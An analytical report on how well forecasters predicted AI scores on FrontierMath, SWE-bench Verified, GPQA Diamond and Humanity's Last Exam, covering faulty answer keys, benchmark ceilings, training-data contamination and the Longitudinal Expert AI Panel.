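A small error in a problem can deny a model all credit for a correct answer. In one of the public sample problems, the answer key was wrong for the question as printed, so several models that answered the printed question correctly did not match the key. Epoch AI found and fixed that error in January, well before the full review.

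Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models scored higher on the corrected test and that their ranking stayed similar. The rise seems to have been large. Epoch AI's page on GPT-5.2 gives a mathematics score of 67%, apparently for the corrected Tiers 1 to 3, compared with just over 40% on the old version.

The errors limited how high a model could score on the old version, which changes the meaning of several earlier results. If none of the 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1 to 3 could earn a point, the maximum was about 57%. The true limit was probably somewhat higher, because a model could still match the answer key on some of them. But even a model that solved every sound problem would have needed points on nearly two-thirds of the faulty ones to score 85%. The Metaculus question about passing 85% before 2026 therefore had very little chance of resolving Yes, however good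 the models were at mathematics.

The errors also change how to read Epoch AI's finding that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. That figure matches the share of sound problems almost exactly, but probably by coincidence, because otherwise the models of October 2025 would together have solved every sound problem and no faulty one. Still, errors must explain a good part of the remaining 43%, which Epoch AI had mostly attributed to difficulty.

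The settled questions don't need to be reopened, because they asked for the best score on a certain date, and 40.7% was the best score on the test as it then existed. It is less certain whether the forecasters were right about AI. Measured against 67%, the early survey median would have been 56 points too low instead of 30. The later median of about 51% would have been 16 points too low instead of 10 too high, and the Metaculus median of 65.7%, the largest overestimate in the table, would have been only 1.3 points too low.

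That comparison is unfair in one respect, because a corrected test would also have given o3 a higher starting score, and people would have raised their forecasts accordingly. If the errors reduced every score by the same proportion, o3's 24% would have been about 40% on the corrected test, and a forecast rise of 27 points would have led to 67%. The assumption is crude and the exact match is luck, but the example shows how faulty problems can make forecasters look too optimistic by shrinking the rise in scores as well as the scores themselves.

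The same excuse doesn't apply to the early respondents, whose forecasts were much too low on either version. Models were solving 2% or less when these respondents answered, and no plausible correction would have made that a high score.

Correcting the benchmark can change how an open question resolves, even if no new model is released. In April 2026, Manifold's market on passing 85% before 2027 stood at 35%. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3. The similar market for 2028 can resolve on any credible report of an average above 85%. Its creator has discretion over validity, and there is no stated rule for new versions of the benchmark. A trader who correctly predicted the models' progress on the old test could lose money because Epoch AI corrected it.

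Manifold's question on the best Tier 4 score in 2026 allowed for a new version, but only one of "comparable difficulty". The corrected problems are about as hard as their writers intended, yet models score higher on them. Whether the new version counts as comparable depends on whether difficulty means the mathematics required or the score a given model is likely to get.

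## SWE-bench Verified, where forecasts were too high

Faulty problems also make it harder to judge the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, the one benchmark in the AI 2025 survey on which the median forecast was clearly too high. Respondents expected a best score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual best was 80.9%. The AI Futures Project had overshot by more on the same benchmark a few months earlier. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many of the hardest problems had tests that reject correct answers. This seems to explain part of both misses, but it can't explain all of them, because in April a model scored 93.9% on the same 500 problems.

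### How the test works

The problems come from 12 public repositories (collections of files that make up software projects). Each problem is based on a bug report or a request for a small change that a programmer has since dealt with. A model gets the report and the code as it stood before the programmer's change, and has to edit the code. It never sees the tests used to score it, and gets credit only if they all pass. Some tests fail on the old code and check whether the model has fixed the bug or made the requested change, while others pass on the old code and check whether the model has broken anything else.

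The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many problems with vague descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of them, with three checking each one, and kept 500. It announced the release of these 500 in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024).

Most of the 500 problems are small. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), the reviewers thought that an engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the problems, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three problems. These estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers try four of the problems rated under 15 minutes, the work took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

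A model's score also depends on its scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% with an ordinary scaffold and 70.2% with a purpose-built one. Developers have also left out problems that would not run on their machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems. If the 23 missing problems counted as failures, a score of 75% would fall to between 71% and 72%, though the true effect is probably much smaller.

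### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. It included a forecast that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. In its later review, the AI Futures Project gave the starting score as 72% and the best actual score as 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, and called progress on the test "surprisingly slow". The gain ratio is

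$$\frac{74.5 - 72}{85 - 72} \approx 0.19$$

which is far worse than the survey's 0.56. It is also well below the group's estimate for all of the scenario's quantitative predictions together, which was that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The ratio probably understates the progress, because its two scores were obtained in different ways. The starting score of 72% appears to be OpenAI's disputed best-of-five figure for o3, while Opus 4.1's 74.5% came from single attempts. Anthropic had already reported 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 when the model wrote several solutions and a selection step chose one. Using that figure as the result increases the gain from 2.5 points to 8 and raises the ratio to 0.63, which still means the forecast was too high.

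The same scenario did better on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, where it predicted a score of 65% by mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, took August as the deadline and found scores of 62% in late September and 70% in early October. The forecast was therefore about a month early, though OSWorld's developers had changed most of the test's tasks in July. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, nobody had reached 85% even by the end of the year.

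### Forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold

Users of both platforms forecast the best score at the end of 2025. The table sets their medians beside the survey's.

| Forecasters | Time of forecast | Median | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, survey question, 5 people | late December 2024 | 79.8% | +1.1 |
| AI 2025 survey, 378 people | to 20 January 2025 | 88% | −7.1 |
| Metaculus, Harvard question, 10 people | February 2025 | 94.2% | −13.3 |
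| Manifold, survey question | 29 October 2025 | about 83% | about −2 |
| Manifold, separate question | 30 October 2025 | about 87% | about −6 |
| Metaculus, survey question | last estimate | 81.8% | −0.9 |

The most accurate early forecast, on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, came from five people, too few to credit with much insight. The question's last estimate was also close, but most of the year's results may have been public by then.

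The worst forecast was on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), a question from Harvard's AI Safety Student Team that was open for eight days in February. The forecast's lower quartile was 90.5%, so even the more cautious forecasters were about 10 points too high. As on FrontierMath, the largest overestimate came in the weeks after o3 was announced.

The two Manifold markets show how loosely a thinly traded price can reflect the evidence. In *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, traders put the chance of a score of 85% or more at 36%. A day later, traders in *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?* put it at 61%. The first market followed the survey's rules, while the second accepted official announcements of scores from the standard method, but that difference hardly seems enough to explain a gap of 25 points.

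Metaculus users also forecast when the score would reach certain levels, and their dates were slightly too late for 75% and much too early for 90%. Eleven people on Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) had a median date of 2 August 2025, and the question resolved as 12 June, seven weeks earlier. (Metaculus must therefore have counted a system that the AI Futures Project left out when it gave 74.5% as the best score.) In a copy of Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) from about February 2025, 13 people had a median date of 21 September 2025, which was more than six months too early.

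Forecasts for the original SWE-bench did not have this problem. On Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024), the median forecast from 25 people for the end of 2024 was 30.9%, and the result was 29.4%. But scores near 30% were far below any limit that faulty tasks could impose.

### Why the arguments for a high score failed

Epoch AI read the survey respondents' explanations for their high forecasts. Some had argued that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are well suited to fixing bugs. This was reasonable, but o3 was already a reasoning model, so anyone who started from its 71.7% and added a large gain for reasoning was partly counting the same improvement twice.

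Other respondents pointed out that AI companies were trying to do well on this benchmark. Anthropic often put it first when it announced a model, and some people at the companies worked specifically on raising the score. In early 2025 one Manifold trader thought 75% was possible with a couple of months of engineering and no new model. Such engineering helps when a model fails because it searches the code badly or uses its tools wrongly, but it helps much less when a problem's tests require something that the bug report doesn't mention.

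There was also an argument from the shape of the curve. Benchmark scores often follow an S-curve, with slow progress at first, a steep middle and a flat end, and respondents thought that a test at 72% was still on the steep part. On the simplest S-curve, the speed at which a score $s$ rises is proportional to

$$s\left(1 - \frac{s}{C}\right)$$

where $C$ is the highest score possible. If $C$ is 100%, this is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.20 at 72% and 0.11 at 88%. The curve was therefore still fairly steep at the start of the year, but it would have flattened a good deal before reaching the forecast. If $C$ is only 84%, the speed at 72% is already down to 0.10, half of what it would be on a faultless test. The respondents' argument depended on an assumption about the ceiling that few of them seem to have checked.

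The survey's timing probably pushed the forecasts even higher. According to Manifold's background for traders, the best score had risen from 49% in October 2024 to about 62% in December, and o3 then reached 71.7%. After such fast gains, another 16 points in a year must have looked modest. Then the public leaderboard stalled, and a trader complained that the top score had risen by only 2.4 points in three months.

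Epoch AI's reviewer thought the respondents' arguments were broadly right and was puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90%. He suggested that this might just be chance. Chance in the timing of new models is a much more plausible explanation than chance in the choice of problems, given what happened in April 2026. The standard error of a score of 80.9% on 500 problems is under 2 points, which is too small to explain the shortfall.

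### Whether faulty problems stopped scores near 80%

Early in 2025, one Manifold trader recognized that the outcome might depend on how many of the test's problems were faulty. He expected a score above 90% if about 3% were faulty and below 90% if about 7% were.

Epoch AI's reviewer doubted this explanation in early 2026, partly because of an estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. Brand and Denain had made that estimate in June 2025. They listed the 85 problems that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid under deliberately strict criteria. At the same rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. When they allowed for similar faults among problems that only one or two of the five systems had solved, the figure rose to 10%.

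Even their upper figure would have made 88% a demanding forecast. That score requires solving 440 of the 500 problems. If 50 are faulty and earn nothing, a system has to solve 440 of the remaining 450.

The reviewer also cited Epoch AI's own runs, in which 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. This shows that 80% was not an absolute limit. But, as with the pooled FrontierMath runs, no single system had scored that high, and some of the successes may have been lucky guesses at what a faulty test required. The survey's median was one percentage point above even this combined score.

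On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, a critique of a benchmark it had created itself. It had run o3 64 times on every problem and selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable person or model.

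In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details of one particular solution. For example, one problem is to make a tool that draws diagrams of code take account of type hints (notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds). The tests import a function called *get_annotation*, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so an otherwise correct solution that uses another name fails.

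Another 18.8% had tests that covered work missing from the description. One such problem comes from a change that fixed three separate bugs in a mathematics library. The model gets a description of only one bug but has to pass the tests for all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

In whole numbers, OpenAI found about 82 faulty problems:

$$\frac{0.594 \times 138}{500} \approx \frac{82}{500} = 16.4\%$$

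A system that solved all 418 sound problems and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, which is below both the survey's 88% and the 85% in *AI 2027*. To reach 88%, it would also have to solve 22 of the faulty problems.

The gap between OpenAI's 16.4% and Epoch AI's 5% to 10% comes mostly from disagreement about what counts as a fault. Brand and Denain rejected 35% of the hard problems they examined, and OpenAI rejected 59%. Applying the 35% to OpenAI's 138 problems gives 48 faulty ones, or just under 10% of the benchmark, the top of Epoch AI's range. OpenAI had more reviewers per problem, so its figure deserves more weight. But whether a test is unfair is partly a matter of opinion, because a good programmer can sometimes guess an unstated name from how the rest of the code is written.

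### Models that already knew the answers

The limit of 83.6% applies only if models fail the faulty problems, but they sometimes solve them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

One of these tasks required adding a setting called *edit_only* to Django, the web framework that nearly half of the benchmark's tasks come from. The task description does not explicitly include this requirement. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a setting with this name around version 4.1, and the model used it. This information was in Django's public release notes, which were evidently part of the model's training data.

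To find out how common such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID number. These are selected examples, so they prove that exposure happened but not how many points it added.

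GPT-5.2's 31 problems are probably among the 82 faulty ones. If so, they were worth about 6 points, and its practical limit was close to 90%, not 84%. No system scored above 80.9% in 2025, so GPT-5.2 solved at most about 404 problems. If it solved all 31 in a single run, it solved at most 373 of the 418 sound problems and failed at least 45. Bad tests don't explain those failures, so GPT-5.2 was less capable than an 88% score would have required.

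Removing the faulty problems doesn't vindicate the survey's forecast, because it raises the starting score as well as the later one, as on FrontierMath. The later score becomes 373 out of 418, or 89%, close to the forecast of 88%. The starting score becomes 87%, since o3 consistently solved 362 of the 418. That figure somewhat favors o3, because OpenAI looked for faults only among the problems o3 had trouble with, but nobody who saw a score of 87% would have forecast only 88% a year later.

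Correcting for exposure to the benchmark in training would, if anything, make the forecast look worse. The organisers' rules allowed such an adjustment. The result would have been about 75% if they had made one and the best system of 2025 had gained as much from exposure as GPT-5.2 did. However, OpenAI published its evidence seven weeks after the deadline, and nobody has measured the effect well enough to make the correction.

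### When a model passed 88%

In the first months of 2026, scores seemed to have reached their limit. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.6%, almost identical to the best score of 2025.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 93.9% over five runs, or about 469 of the 500 problems. OpenAI considered 82 of the 500 faulty, so even if Mythos solved all the other 418, it must also have solved at least 51 of those 82. Either many of those problems were fairer than OpenAI thought, or Mythos had learned what their tests required.

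Anthropic tried to rule out memorization as the main explanation. It had a Claude model compare each solution with the original human fix and estimate the probability that the solver was reproducing that fix. It also checked for copied comments. Anthropic then removed the suspicious problems and scored the models again. At its reference setting, which removed between 8% and 15% of each benchmark it checked, Mythos's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points before the removals, so most of it remained.

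This is reasonable evidence that Mythos was a much better programmer than Opus 4.6, but weaker evidence that memorisation did not raise its 93.9% score. Such a comparison can miss a model that has memorised only a name from the release notes, as GPT-5.2 had with *edit_only*, and writes the rest of the solution in its own way. Anthropic also acknowledges that its results are consistent with Mythos having memorised some of the harder problems.

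Scores also rose on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. Mythos scored 77.8% on it, and Opus 4.6 scored 53.4%. According to OpenAI, the best score on the benchmark's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Leaked answers to SWE-bench Verified can't easily explain all of that increase, although SWE-bench Pro also draws on public code, so its answers could have leaked too.

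Hidden tests can be too lenient as well as too strict. METR (2026) compared test results with the decisions of software maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, and found that the maintainers would reject many solutions that had passed the tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, so their high standards explain some of these rejections. METR also found tentative signs that models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests.

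The survey's forecast of 88% therefore came true about 14 weeks late, if we count Mythos, a model the public could not use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held Mythos back over safety concerns. Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, scored 87.6% according to Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained*, two problems short of 88%. The 85% forecast in *AI 2027* came true seven to nine months late, depending on what "mid-2025" covers.

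Both explanations for the miss are therefore partly right. Models in 2025 were still failing dozens of sound problems, so progress was slower than forecasters expected. The faulty tests also made the last 15 points much harder to gain than the earlier ones, which few forecasters had allowed for. We can't tell how much each contributed without scores on a corrected version, but 14 weeks is a small error for a forecast made a year ahead. By December 2025, when the best score had barely passed 80%, five traders on Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* thought 2026 was the most likely year, with a probability of 41%.

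## GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam on prediction platforms

Users of Metaculus and Manifold underestimated AI scores on GPQA Diamond and overestimated them on Humanity's Last Exam. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, they expected the best score at the end of 2024 to be about 80%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder test, most of their median forecasts during 2025 were above 50%, but the best scores without tools at the end of the year were around 40%. The apparent size of these errors depends heavily on which date's forecast is used.

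### GPQA Diamond from 39% to the mid-90s

The full GPQA has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the subject answered 65% correctly, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. The Diamond set consists of the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

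GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the test came out in 2023. According to Manifold, the best score by 15 March 2024 was 59.5%, from Claude 3 Opus, which answered each question 32 times and was graded on its most common answer. OpenAI reported 87.7% for o3 in December 2024, and Google reported 93.8% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in November 2025. The best scores of 2026 have been in the mid-90s.

In March 2024, the Metaculus user romeodean (2024) asked *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* Metaculus' *In the following years, what will be the highest LLM scores* covers several years. A snapshot of this second question saved by January 2025 lists four medians without their years. Judging by later snapshots, the first two are for 2024 and 2025. The 2024 median is so far below o3's 87.7% that people probably made these forecasts before OpenAI announced the model. For the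 2025 result, the table uses Google's own figure of 93.8%, not an official resolution.

| Best score at the end of | Time of forecast | Forecasters | Median | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | probably before o3 | not shown | 80.5% | +7.2 |
| 2024 | at closing | 31 | 87.6% | +0.1 |
| 2025 | probably before o3 | not shown | 87.5% | +6.3 |
| 2025 | during 2025 | about 20 | 93.0% to 93.5% | +0.3 to +0.8 |

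Both results were above the upper quartile of the early forecasts, which was 83.3% for 2024 and 91.9% for 2025. The early forecasters were about right on the pace of 2025, expecting the score to rise by 7 points when it rose by 6. Their forecasts for both years were too low mainly because they had not foreseen o3.

Manifold also had a question on the best Diamond score of 2024, from the same Harvard student team that asked about SWE-bench Verified. Its price history can't be recovered. The most successful trader made 221 mana and the next only 20, so there was probably too little trading for the prices to be very informative.

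### Which moment of a forecast to score

The closing median of 87.6% was almost exactly right because o3's score had been public for more than a week when the question closed. *What will be the best score on the GAIA benchmark before 2025?* (romeodean, 2024) asked about a test of AI assistants, and its final median was also close, at 65 against a result of 65.12. Final medians like these show that users follow the news, but they aren't evidence that anyone predicted the result in advance.

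Metaculus partly deals with this by setting a "spot scoring time", when it scores whatever forecast is standing. For the GPQA question this was 27 March 2024, three days after opening, when the best score was about 60%. The median at that moment would show how well users could forecast nine months ahead. The public record of the question shows only the closing median, so we can't tell whether Metaculus users expected 65% or 85% that spring.

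Scoring forecasts early has its own drawback, since few people may have answered after three days. Averaging the error over a question's whole life includes more forecasters, but it also gives them credit for the days after the result was known. To compare groups, I think it's best to score every question at the same lead time, such as six months before the deadline, and ignore everything later. The surviving snapshots rarely allow this because they exist only for the days when someone happened to save them, so a difference between two platforms may only reflect which one was saved later.

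### How guessing and wrong keys narrow the scale

A system that knows nothing about science will get about 25% on GPQA Diamond by picking answers at random. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

so GPT-4's 39% corresponds to knowing about 19% of the answers. This is a simplification, because a model can often rule out one or two options without knowing the right one. But it shows that points on this test are worth more than they look. The 7-point error for 2024, from 80.5% to 87.7%, becomes a 10-point error in the share of answers known, from 74% to 84%.

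Wrong answer keys limit how high an accurate system can score. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), experts reviewed all 198 GPQA Diamond questions and marked seven as unreliable because they disagreed with the question writers. If all seven keys are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score 191 out of 198, or 96.5%.

Two other checks are roughly consistent with that. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the pattern of models' answers to look for suspicious keys and flagged 6 of 165 Diamond questions (3.6%). These errors are unconfirmed, and the study treats the GPQA keys as correct because only specialists could settle the matter. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a hand check of three questions, of which one probably had a wrong key, another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

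The usable range therefore runs from 25% to about 96.5%. In March 2024, when the best score was 59.5%, about half of that range was still open, and a forecaster could be badly wrong. By the start of 2025, only 87.7% to 96.5% was left. A forecaster who knew only those two numbers could have picked the midpoint, 92%, and missed by less than 2 points. The Metaculus medians of about 93% were slightly closer, but the difference is too small to be meaningful on a set of 198 questions. One question is worth half a point, and the standard error of a score near 94% is 1.7 points.

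Some forecasters don't seem to have allowed for errors in the answer key. Two later Metaculus medians for the end of 2026 were 97.2% and 98.2%. To score 98.2%, a system would have to match the key on about 194 questions, including at least three of the seven whose keyed answers are doubtful.

A small market on Manifold (2025) has an even harder condition, perhaps by accident, because it requires a system to score 95% on the full set of 448 questions. Six traders put 67% on this happening in 2026. The full set includes questions on which the experts disagreed, and the experts scored only 74% even after discounting their own clear mistakes. Companies normally report the Diamond score, and the 88.4% listed in the market's description as the best result in July 2025 was probably a Diamond score. A trader who bets on the basis of Diamond scores could therefore lose even if a system reaches 95%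 on Diamond.

### Humanity's Last Exam and its 50% mark

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. A $500,000 prize pool and the offer of co-authorship attracted nearly 1,000 question writers. The exam covers more than a hundred subjects, from quantum mechanics to classical ballet. Only 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options each, so random guessing would score below 5% on the whole exam.

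The organisers tested each question on several leading models and accepted it only if the models failed. For multiple-choice questions, they allowed one model to answer correctly, in case it had guessed. The first scores were therefore low by design. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, while o3-mini scored 13.4% on the questions without images. A new model can gain a few points by making different mistakes from the models used in the filter. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) warned in *Humanity's Last Exam* against reading much into small changes near zero.

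"Humanity's Last Exam" also called it "plausible" for models to pass 50% on the exam by the end of 2025. This is weaker than a forecast, because a person could call something plausible at a probability of 20% or 60%. Many forecasters on the platforms nevertheless ended up predicting a score near 50%.

The main Metaculus question on the exam, *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025), opened on 18 March 2025. Manifold had two markets, both of which listed Scale AI's leaderboard as their main source. In *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?*, traders bet on whether the best score would pass certain thresholds. In *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam*, they bet on which ten-point range it would fall into. The Manifold medians below are calculated from the traders' probabilities. Errors are measured from 37.2%, a year-end score for Gemini 3 Pro without tools.

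| Question | Time of forecast | Forecasters | Median | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | undated, first snapshot | 14 | 64.6% | −27 |
| Manifold, thresholds | May 2025 | 55 | about 53% | −16 |
| Manifold, ranges | May 2025 | 66 | about 44% | −7 |
| Metaculus | by mid-July 2025 | 24 | 55.4% | −18 |
| Manifold, ranges | August 2025 | 77 | about 53% | −16 |
| Metaculus | undated | 47 | 61% | −24 |
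| Metaculus | undated | 54 | 51.9% | −15 |
| Metaculus | by early November 2025 | 60 | 50.1% | −13 |

The number of forecasters shows the order of the Metaculus snapshots, but not their dates. None of the three questions had resolved when the last surviving snapshots were taken, so these errors are calculated from reported scores rather than official resolutions.

All eight medians were too high. Even the lower quartile in the first Metaculus snapshot, 50.6%, was 13 points above the year-end score. By spring, Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 18.8% on the leaderboard. Measured from that score, the gain ratio is 0.40 for the first median and 0.73 for the most accurate, Manifold's 44%.

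Traders in the two Manifold markets disagreed, although both markets concerned the same leaderboard and deadline. In May, those in the threshold market gave a 55% chance of a score above 50%, while those in the other market gave 37%. Over the summer, the second group became less accurate, lowering their probability for the 30% to 40% range, which included Gemini 3 Pro's score, from 22% to 13%. One trader had objected early on that the market's average of 53.6% was too high.

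By 6 December the threshold market on Manifold had 108 traders, and its probability of passing 50% was 11%. If the best score counted as below 50%, the market's Brier score was 0.30 in May and 0.01 in December. A table that used the December forecast would therefore show the traders as very accurate, even though their May forecast was worse than saying 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

Individual forecasts could be further off. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of public predictions, includes one by the X user chatgpt21, who expected 75% by the end of the year. The review marks it false, citing Gemini 3 Pro's 37.2%. Most of the predictions about 2025 that the review checked were too optimistic, but it warns that people who publish striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive. Such a collection is therefore a poor guide to what people in general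 believed.

### Scores with and without tools

Being able to search the web and run code gives a system a large advantage on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests obscure knowledge. Google reported 45.8% for Gemini 3 Pro with these tools, about 8 points more than without them. In July 2025 xAI had already announced 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy, but with tools and only on the questions without images. Whether a system reached 50% in 2025 depends on whether one counts that kind of score.

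No model reached it without tools. Google's best figure for the year was 41.0%, for Gemini 3 Deep Think. The best score on 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. FutureSearch's *What accuracy (%) will Gemini 3.5 Pro achieve on Humanity's Last Exam* confirms that this score was without tools, though it attributes it to a later version of Deep Think.

Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says that people often confuse results for the full exam with results for its text-only part, and that the official leaderboard leaves out tools. Zoom sells AI products and had an interest in a ranking that includes them, but traders on Manifold were also unsure whether tools counted. One asked whether models with web search were eligible, another answered that an AI with tools is still an AI, and a third asked whether that would include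 live chat with human experts. The market's creator then tied the result more firmly to outside sources, which in practice favoured scores without tools.

This may explain part of the overestimate. Someone who had read about Grok 4 Heavy in July had good reason to forecast 50% or more, and the August to November medians would have been only a few points off as forecasts of scores with tools. But this can't explain the first Metaculus median, which was 14 points above even Grok 4 Heavy's text-only score.

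The choice of tester matters less, but it can still change a score by a few points. Gemini 3 Pro's score without tools was 37.2% in the review of predictions and 38.3% on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). It was 40.4% in a test by researchers at Alibaba, who used only text questions and averaged five runs. The difference between 38.3% and 40.4% would have been enough to change which bets paid out in Manifold's market on score ranges.

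### Wrong answers in the exam's key

The organisers' filter for difficulty also let errors through. If a question's answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly appear to fail, so the question passes. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. If each attempt was a separate question, 3% had wrong answer keys and all of those passed, then 2,100 of the 13,000, or 16%, would have wrong keys. Human reviewers then checked the questions that passed, but they did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

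Three groups have since estimated how many errors remain. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, examined the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and that the rest depended on interpretation.

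Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. If one dissenting expert had been enough to reject an answer, the figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's. They argue that a lone reviewer can miss an old paper that settles the question and that the question's author knows. The argument is fair, though the organisers were judging their own exam. They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set.

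Alibaba researchers Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough check, in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The figure of 668 understates how many questions had correct answer keys, because many revisions changed only the accompanying explanation, which doesn't affect scores. Many of the uncertain questions come from subjects where the team could not settle what was right.

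Their test results allow a better estimate of the faults that matter. GPT-5.2's score rose by 9.95 points on the whole text-only set and by 38.04 points on the questions whose wording or answer they had changed. If all of the gain came from the changed questions, their share of the set is

$$\frac{9.95}{38.04} \approx 0.26$$

and most of the other models give nearly the same figure. Models still matched the old key on 8% to 20% of these questions. If a perfect system also matched 20% of them, and every other question was sound, its score on the original exam would be about 79%. The organisers' 15.4% would put the maximum at about 85%. It could also be well below 79% if many of the uncertain questions are faulty.

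The forecast of 75% therefore required a system to answer nearly every sound question correctly. The maximum achievable score mattered less for forecasts of 50% or 60%, since no system came near it in 2025, but the faulty questions still lowered every score. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 40.4% to 48.2% on the corrected questions. As on FrontierMath, the starting scores would have risen too, so the faults account for at most about 8 points of the forecasters' error.

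Even after this correction, the models' scores may be too high. GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the changed questions, but its results imply only about 40% on the others. Perhaps some easy questions passed the filter only because their keys were wrong, so models would be expected to score well on them after correction. But Zhai and colleagues also used several models to help check the answers. If the human experts who made the final decisions relied on those models, the new key would favour answers that models tend to give.

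## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public. On Metaculus and Manifold, the people behind a median forecast change from week to week, so the median can move even if nobody changes their mind. Results are now available for four of the AI benchmarks the panel forecast, though some of the questions remain open. The panel's median forecasts for all four were too low or look likely to be. Superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts did on the two benchmarks for which the institute published both groups' medians, the reverse of the 2022 tournament.

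### How the institute chose the panel

The institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 people from think tanks and other policy organisations, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute looked for computer scientists among the most cited authors and those with the best-rated papers at leading conferences, and for industry staff among contributors to the largest models and employees of well-funded companies. It also invited the people on *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI, 12 of whom joined, and let invitees recommend others.

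Of the about 4,000 people on its lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey. The other 59 experts presumably came through recommendations and other routes. People connected with the effective altruism movement made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. The institute corrects for this by giving more weight to under-represented groups, and says that its main results hardly change. But weighting only corrects for traits that the institute recorded. If people who enjoy forecasting were more likely to take part, and they expect slower or faster progress than their colleagues, the results would still be biased.

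Each of the four expert professions gets a quarter of the weight, so half goes to economists and policy specialists, who may know little about any particular benchmark. This probably matters less than it might seem, because differences between the professions were small and rarely statistically significant.

The institute invited 67 superforecasters, and 60 took part. The public sample has about 1,400 people, mostly keen participants in the institute's earlier studies, and is weighted to resemble the US population. The institute planned monthly surveys for at least three years but had completed eight by mid-May 2026, about one every six weeks.

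Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters $1,000, plus prizes for accuracy. In the first three waves, the median superforecaster nevertheless spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the median expert. Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and had written 1.7 million words of explanation by the end of the third wave.

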